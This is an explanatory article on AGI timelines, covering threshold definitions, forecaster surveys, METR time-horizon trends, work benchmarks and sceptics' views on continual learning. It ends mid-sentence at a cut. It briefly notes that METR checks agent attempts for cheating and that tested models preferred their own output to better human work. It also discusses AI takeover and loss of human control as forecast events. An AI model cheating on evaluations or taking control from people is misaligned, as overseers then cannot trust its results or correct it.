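# AGI timelines: when AI will do most knowledge work, and when it could threaten humanity's survival

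## What are forecasters of AGI putting a date on?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can do, but people agree on little beyond that. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia defines it as AI with human-level ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. Even people who apply the same definition to the same system can disagree about whether it is AGI. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, describes one such disagreement. The writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, basically met OpenAI's definition, and Cotra replied that it could not yet do useful things such as run a vending machine at a profit. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI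 2027*, has mostly given up on the term, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones instead.

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AI will cross some threshold of capability. Two thresholds matter most. *Knowledge-work AGI* is AI that reliably does most economically useful non-physical tasks, such as accounting, programming and analysis, at a professional level and an acceptable cost. *Existential-risk-level AI* is AI capable of causing human extinction or permanently taking control from humanity, whatever method produced it. A forecaster may expect both in the same year or decades apart, and an "AGI date" alone doesn't show which one is meant.

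### How to read a date

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates, which we can describe with $F(t)$, the chance that the event has happened by time $t$. $F(t)$ starts near zero, rises, and may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen. The median is the date at which $F(t)$ reaches 50%, and the quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%. The spread matters as much as the median, because a forecaster whose median is thirty years away may still give the event a one-in-four chance of happening within ten.

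A forecaster's median date can also differ from the most likely date. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives quartiles for AGI and a single most likely scenario, in which AGI comes a few years before his median. This is normal when a probability distribution has a long tail of late dates.

Few people have a whole probability curve in mind, so surveys estimate one from a few points. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) took three year-and-probability pairs from each respondent, fitted a gamma distribution to them (a family of curves that starts at zero in the present and trails off slowly in later years) and averaged the curves. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and named the years. The other half received fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and named the probabilities. Both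 methods ask for points on the same curve and should give matching answers, but on one central question the median wait was twice as long among people who received intervals. This adds a large uncertainty to the forecasts, separate from any disagreement about AI. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate and weight the two equally.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters. It asks about AGI in two steps, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists first give the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. Then, assuming this happens, they give the years by which it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of having happened. The median year from the second question is therefore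 conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100. If $p$ is the answer to the first question and $G(t)$ is the conditional probability by time $t$, the unconditional probability of AGI by time $t$ is $p \times G(t)$, which reaches 50% only when $G(t) = 0.5/p$. For a panelist with $p$ = 80%, this happens when $G(t)$ = 62.5%, so the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not is later than the median they gave. For a panelist with $p$ under 50%, no such date exists before 2100.

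Forecasts also come with conditions that are easy to miss. Grace and colleagues asked respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, assuming that science continues without major negative disruption. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a delay caused by a government-ordered pause would not show that its dates were wrong.

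A group's median also doesn't show how uncertain each forecaster is or how much the forecasters disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that each of these accounts for roughly half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts.

### The thresholds

Forecasters use the abbreviation HLMI for different levels of AI capability. For Grace and colleagues, it stands for "high-level machine intelligence" and means that unaided machines can accomplish every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses a lower threshold for "human-level machine intelligence", requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI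 means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and the definition doesn't mention physical work or price.

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by which staff a leading AI company could do without. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the plainest wording of the coding milestone. The table lists these milestones alongside the other thresholds that forecasters use.

| Threshold | What the AI must be able to do | Scope and conditions | Who uses it |
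|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks | On sale commercially; running cost no more than five times that of human labour; human performance as of 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AGI, as a share of jobs | Be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Ability, whether or not employers use it | Astral Codex Ten |
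| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Physical tasks count; feasibility, not adoption | Grace and colleagues |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Code so well that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work | Software engineering only | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do research so well that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI | AI research only | Lifland and colleagues |
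| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Working test: automate 95% of US remote jobs after three months' preparation | AI Futures Project |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| Human-like learning | Learn from as few examples as a person, adapt as well to new problems, and be as reliable and as original | No list of jobs and no price | Some sceptics of near-term AGI |

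Small differences in wording can change which systems qualify. An AI could meet LEAP's definition while leaving a tenth of the tasks in every occupation to people, so it might not fully replace a single job. It would not meet the definition if it fell short in even one occupation, however good it was in the others. Alexander's definition requires AI to be able to do entire jobs, but allows one job in ten to be beyond its abilities. The definitions also differ on cost. A system that costs four times as much as a human worker can count as AGI for LEAP, though few employers would want it for work that people can do. HLMI requires machines to cost less than human workers.

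Wording can also change answers in ways that nobody has explained. Grace and colleagues asked separately about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Respondents put this more than sixty years later than HLMI, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have read the question as about adoption, despite an explicit instruction to consider feasibility, or that thinking through particular jobs first changed their expectations.

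Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, defines AGI by four conditions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that these include general robotic abilities but not the ability to pursue a goal over a long stretch of work. If robotics progresses slowly, the conditions could remain unmet long after AI has taken over office work. A system could also meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

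Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher are deliberately narrow milestones, and neither requires an AI that can do a lawyer's job. They differ mainly in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Both matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher might reach TED-AI soon afterwards, or a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow it down.

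Superintelligence is harder to pin down, since no human example exists. The AI Futures Project defines it by distance, and for one special case, a superintelligent AI *researcher*, it measures the distance in standard deviations of human skill:

$$s_{AI} - s_{top} = 2\,(s_{top} - s_{median})$$

If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median one, the AI must be nine above. Nobody knows what a researcher at that level would do in practice.

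Definitions built on human-like learning concern the kind of mind a system has, rather than the work an employer would pay it to do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, describes a closely related definition from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. It requires AI to match a well-educated adult across all the core abilities in a standard model of human cognition. Systems from 2024 and 2025 fail because their abilities are uneven, with strong knowledge and very weak long-term memory. That weakness might not matter to a company that wants its invoices processed. The argument for so strict a bar is that nothing less could automate all human labour or outwit humanity. For anyone who accepts this argument, the two main thresholds fall close together.

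Forecasters of existential danger date a separate set of events. Alexander defines a *point of no return*, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. That depends partly on the AI's ability and partly on how much of the economy and government it already runs. Alexander distinguishes this point from the arrival of a very strong form of superintelligence, which could advance technology by a century in one year if it had its own labs and factories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other events that a "timeline" may date, including the end of human involvement in AI research, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. He also quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use "no longer in control" to mean extinction and others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence. The two could be years apart.

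### What counts as a new paradigm

A paradigm is the basic method behind a generation of AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the steps that led to today's systems: neural networks in the 1950s, a many-layered version in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. Later steps kept most of what came before. A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another through adjustable connections, or weights. Training gradually changes the weights to improve the outputs. Deep learning trains networks with many layers on a great deal of data. The large language models behind chatbots use a network design called the transformer, which lets each word in a passage draw directly on the words before it.

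Companies train a language model in two broad stages. It begins with imitation. The model receives a stretch of human text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then shifts the weights so that the token the human author really wrote becomes more probable. Formally, it minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Repeated over an enormous quantity of text, this gives the network grammar, facts and a good deal of the reasoning that people put into writing.

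The next stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, people or software score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the chatbots of 2022, the scores came from human preferences. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and software can do much of the scoring because it can check whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. The AI Futures Project thinks a big increase in this kind of training from 2024 onwards is a likely reason AI progress sped up.

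The two stages may have different limits. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom and Doom 1* that language models get almost all their power from imitation, which takes them quickly to the edge of existing human knowledge but leaves it unclear how they would go much further. One reader commented on the post that reinforcement learning has no such limit where a computer can check the answer, because nobody needs to have solved the problem beforehand.

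People differ on how new an idea must be to count as a new paradigm. Alexander compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree and asks how far back AGI and today's chatbots share an ancestor. By his account, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but will not be a language model, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Some of Byrnes's readers have a smaller change in mind, a language model with a few extra parts. The latest new paradigm arrived in 2024 if reasoning models count as one, but in about 2010 if only changes as fundamental as deep learning count.

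### Capability and method

The word AGI conflates two questions: what the AI must be able to do, and whether someone must first discover a new paradigm. Two possible answers to each question give four positions, and at least one well-known person holds each.

| | Current methods can get there | A new paradigm must come first |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge-work AGI** | Scott Alexander, who extrapolates from the progress of language models | Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, who think language models were the wrong turn |
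| **Existential-risk-level AI** | Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects current methods to automate AI research | Steven Byrnes, who expects the dangerous AI to use a new, brain-like algorithm |

Some of these placements are approximate. Alexander allows that existing AI may be unsuited to many jobs in a way its other faults still hide, and he treats this as a reason AGI might come late. He describes LeCun and Marcus as talking about AGI in general, without a list of tasks. Byrnes's test is that an AI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Many professionals could not do that, so a system might fail the test and still take over most office work.

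In the AI Futures Project's account of its model, Kokotajlo grants that current AI may be well short of humans at continual learning (lasting improvement from experience on the job) and at learning from little data. But he doubts that automating AI research requires either. He thinks much larger versions of present systems, with practice on longer and more varied tasks, might be enough, and he expects new paradigms to follow soon after AI is doing the research. So new ideas may well arrive before AI becomes dangerous, though humans need not be the ones who find them.

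Everyone who forecasts both thresholds takes a position in each row, explicitly or not, and the gap between their two dates depends on both positions. If current methods suffice for both thresholds, the dates are close together and current trends can help estimate each of them. If both require the same discovery, the dates may also be close together, but later. Byrnes expects a single design that can pick up any job the way a person does, and he thinks the same design is the dangerous one. The dates are furthest apart if current methods are enough for knowledge work but existential danger requires a breakthrough. Alexander allows for something like this when he notes that the paradigm's limits might start to matter only after AGI, leaving a long wait before AI surpasses the top human geniuses. A forecaster who holds that view can estimate the earlier date from present trends, but the later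 one depends on when someone makes the breakthrough. The opposite case, where ordinary office work needs a new paradigm and existential danger doesn't, sounds odd, but an AI that was superhuman at AI research and hopeless at bookkeeping would fit it.

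## How close is AI to doing most knowledge work reliably?

By late 2026 the best AI systems could finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and one of them completed about 40% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. But they also failed often, and even inside the companies that build them, AI agents reached 80% success only on tasks of a few minutes. Knowledge-work AGI must be reliable and affordable as well as capable, and the usual measures track capability much better than reliability or cost.

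### Measuring ability by the length of a task

The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, from METR, a non-profit research group. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The AI itself may finish a two-hour task in only a few minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent (a model connected to tools that let it act on a computer) then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people check suspicious ones for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length. We can write it as

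$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p = 0.8$ and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

If the curve is shallow ($\beta$ is small), the 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. Claude Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*).

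The curve is shallow because length is only a rough guide to what an AI finds hard. METR examined how an agent using GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64. So a 50% horizon mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. The agent reaches 80% success only on tasks so short that few of them contain anything beyond its ability.

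Horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In spring 2026 the highest 80% horizon rose from about 1.5 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam puts that model's 80% horizon nearer four hours. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about 16 hours, and METR calls its measurements unreliable beyond that length.

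Estimates of the longest time horizons are very uncertain because METR has few hard tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 in its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available in late 2026. According to Naam, Todd converted scores on Anthropic's internal capability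 index into task lengths, so the estimate depends on an older relationship between the two still holding.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

Suppose that AI could take over most office jobs once it could complete a month-long project, about 167 working hours, at 80% success. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2(167 / 3.1) \approx 5.75$$

The horizon would reach one month in about April 2028 if it doubles every four months, or in about September 2029 if it doubles every seven.

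Both rates have some support in METR's data. The 50% horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR finds that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months respectively. The 89-day rate would bring the month-long horizon forward to autumn 2027.

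Errors in timing the human experts matter less than the choice of trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

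Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) allowed for a curved relationship between how long tasks take humans and how hard they are for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AI systems crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so growth rates that include those years may overstate how quickly the next few doublings will come. However, Lee's figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are well past that range, imply two doublings in six months, though with very wide error bars.

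The bigger assumption is that AI will improve at other work as it has at software. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, it needs another 6.6 doublings, which moves the two dates to mid-2030 and mid-2033 even if progress in that field is just as fast. Progress may well be slower, because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answers.

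A month may not be the right target, either. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. An engineer might spend a month on a single problem, but a bookkeeper's month may consist of several hundred short jobs, which an agent with a one-hour horizon might handle if it almost never failed. An agent with a month-long 80% horizon would still fail at one month-long project in five. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now also extrapolate from AI revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers, and the methods give similar dates.

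Data from inside AI companies give a much lower starting point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Time horizons estimated from general capability scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

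METR expected some gap. The people it times know as little about a project as a new hire, and Naam notes that someone who knows the work well might be up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four to explain, which probably comes from the messiness of real work. The starting point makes a large difference to the dates:

| Starting point, at 80% success | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
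|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours on METR's tasks, May 2026 | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 16 minutes on OpenAI's own research tasks, October 2026 | 9.3 | November 2029 | March 2032 |

Even the second row may be too early, because Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. A rough check supports this. If we fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published success rates, assuming typical task lengths of about three and six hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to over two hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The exact numbers are unreliable, because each month has only two data points and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks those points cover. But the pattern is consistent with agents getting better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable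 on short ones.

### Freelance projects and professional research

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on work that clients paid for. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including software, architecture, data analysis, game development and animation, and took professionals over 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and earned $600. An agent attempts the whole project, and human graders compare its result with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

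When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the leader in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise comes from better software around the models, since the Center for AI Safety gave the models it tested in July stronger tools than earlier ones had.

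This is strong evidence that recent progress extends well beyond code, but it doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of knowledge work. The index leans towards design and media, and its projects come with a complete brief, whereas an employee often has to work out what needs doing. A client who used Fable 5.2 would also need a way to tell the acceptable 41% of its work from the rest.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a smaller test using tasks drawn from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it graded the output of six recent models by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled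 for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

Work that scores 65% or even 82% may be of little value to an employer if someone has to find and fix the rest. Epoch's results also show how poorly benchmarks can predict performance on a particular job. Astra and Fable roughly tie on Epoch's own index of benchmark scores. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts Astra 5.5 points *ahead* on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, so some of its result may be particular to Epoch.

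Models showed a similar weakness on METR's newest tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgment, and no program can check the answers.

Impressions from individual users are more favourable. The One Useful Thing post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which it defines as AI that can match most human experts in most kinds of intellectual work done on a computer. When asked to start a business that would need 20 minutes of its owner's time a month, Fable screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. But the post also says that AI is still well behind people in important parts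 of many tasks, and that most jobs involve far more than using a computer.

### Why ability isn't reliability

An AI may be able to do every step of a job and still usually fail at the whole job. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds independently with probability $p$, and one failure ruins the result, then the chance of success is $p^n$. With 99% success per step and 100 steps,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

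For 80% success over the same 100 steps, the agent needs to get each step right 99.8% of the time. For 99% success, it needs 99.99%. On this model, small improvements in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task an agent can finish, which may partly explain why horizons have grown so fast.

Real agents don't behave quite like this, because they can notice mistakes and go back. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors in time. Then only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. Programming makes recovery easy. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals another problem and the agent can run the program again to see whether the fix worked.

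The measured horizons don't fit a constant rate of random slips either, because that would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon ($\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$). For Claude Mythos Preview it was about a fifth, and for Claude Opus 4.5 less than a tenth. Failures cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-5's repeated attempts also showed. An agent that has misunderstood what someone wants may not catch the mistake by checking its own work, because it checks against the same misunderstanding.

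To correct an error, an agent needs some sign of it and a chance to undo it. METR's tasks usually offer both. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin emphasizes differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones: software can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes. An agent can try again after breaking a test program, but it may not recover money it paid to the wrong supplier. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when software scored it. The models in Epoch's study had no automatic test to pass and settled for a first attempt, as you would expect from agents that can't see what is wrong with their work.

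Gary Marcus's main complaint about the time-horizon chart concerns reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, and that nobody has the data to show what happens at 95% or 99%. METR agrees that it can't measure a 99% horizon well, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that this pattern holds for real work.

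Another way to measure reliability is to ask a model the same question several times. On AA-AnalystAgent, which tests whether models can answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. A model with a 91% chance of success on each attempt at every question would get about the same score, because $0.91^5 \approx 0.62$. So would a model that always got five questions in eight right and always failed the other three. An employer could deal with the first model's errors by running it several times and comparing the answers. Repetition wouldn't help with the second model, so the employer would need to know which questions to leave to people.

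### Adoption

Companies are buying AI at a rate more consistent with its benchmark results than with its failures. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's total annualised revenue had been growing tenfold each year and had passed $10 billion. Customers evidently value what they're getting, but we can't tell from revenue whether the AI does the job or helps a person do it.

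OpenAI's researchers are probably among the heaviest users of AI agents. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400, up 62% in a month, or $600,000 over 250 working days. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents for three months. Yet OpenAI describes humans as central to its research, and it hired more people for safety work during 2026. Its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

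The productivity evidence for programmers is less clear. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic staff reported an average speedup of four times. METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. The survey figure is probably too high. After weighing these and other sources, Kokotajlo estimates a speedup of about two times. Doubling programmers' speed is a large economic change, but it leaves companies a long way from being able to do without programmers.

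One explanation for the gap between AI's benchmark results and its use at work is that institutions move slowly. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. A firm has to decide who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, what information it can access and who checks its output, and a better model doesn't immediately settle these questions. If this is the main obstacle, AI could reach the threshold for knowledge-work AGI years before employment figures reflect it.

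The other explanation is that employers hold back because AI can't do the jobs. Naam takes the low success rates inside AI companies as evidence for this. OpenAI's researchers want to use agents, understand them and face few of the obstacles that a bank or hospital would, yet their agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Slow institutions also can't explain Epoch's results or the 59% of RLI projects that Fable 5.2 failed, because in both cases the AI was given the work directly. Some sceptics blame a lack of continual learning, since an agent that doesn't learn on the job never improves with experience as a new employee would.

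Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI hasn't taken over most knowledge work mainly because it isn't yet able to. Institutions probably explain more of the delay in tasks that AI can already do, and their share of the delay will grow as AI fails less often. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a manager who distrusts an agent that fails unpredictably one time in five is responding sensibly to a fault in the agent.

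## What do sceptics say current AI methods lack?

Sceptics of near-term AGI think current AI systems lack capabilities that more of the same training won't provide. The main ones they cite are learning on the job, learning from little data, forming original concepts, and having an internal model of how the world works. These overlap, since a system that needed few examples could learn on the job much more easily. But the evidence for each claim is separate, and a sceptic can be right about one and wrong about the others.

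### Learning on the job

Companies train a language model, freeze its weights and release it. If a user corrects the model, it can often apply the correction for the rest of the session, but it starts the next session with the same weights. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that this is a large part of why it's so hard to get ordinary human-like work out of AI. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, even though the tasks are short and involve only language, which should suit a language model. A new human editor might also start at five but, unlike the model, would improve by noticing what the audience likes and which mistakes keep recurring.

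Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. However good the instructions become, no beginner will play Charlie Parker from them. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even if companies collected far more data on office tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he added that work differs between people and from day to day, so nobody can automate even one job by training a model on a fixed list of skills.

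AI companies have an answer, which Patel sets out in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People often take six months to become productive in a new job. If a model could hold six months of experience in its context window (the text it can take into account at once), it might never need to change its weights. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, a day. That comes to 20 million tokens over 125 working days, while leading models in early 2026 typically offered about one million. Context windows may well grow that much, but models also have to use what's in them well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that models may do worse on long contexts because companies train them on shorter ones.

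When the context window fills up, current agents write a summary and continue from that. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken effort, because the summary left out the reason for it. Better training might help. *When Memories Get Good* proposes, but does not test, rewarding a model both for writing useful memories and for understanding them later, with a penalty for length so that the memories still fit in the window.

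Companies could also retrain their models more often. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Patel, described a company gradually moving towards training its model on real work every week, and eventually every day. Something like this already happens slowly, since each new version of a chatbot reflects what went wrong with the last. According to El Destape's *Exjefes de Google y Apple se unen para lanzar la IA definitiva*, some makers of programming tools frequently release versions improved using customers' corrections, and the start-up Trajectory wants to extend this to other kinds of work. Retraining is better suited to lessons that apply to every customer than to one editor's taste or one firm's unwritten rules, unless each customer gets a separate version of the model.

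Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. In his reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he suggests that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning has the same structure. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also thought that simple fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems. For most useful tasks, he thought the main obstacle was something other than learning on the job.

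Events since then give Greenblatt some support. Agents at OpenAI doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October 2026, and better models and tools probably explain most of that. So a good part of the gap Patel saw in 2025 closed without continual learning. Patel himself offered a clear test of his claim about the rest, which is whether an AI video editor understands his channel and preferences after six months as well as a human editor would. His argument would also fail if frozen models took over most office jobs.

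### Why notes differ from changed weights

Experience can affect a language model's behaviour by changing its weights or its context. The context includes prompts, summaries, saved memories and retrieved documents. How a transformer works helps explain why sceptics care about the difference.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it up through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, it can combine a token's numbers with those of earlier tokens, but only as they stood one layer below:

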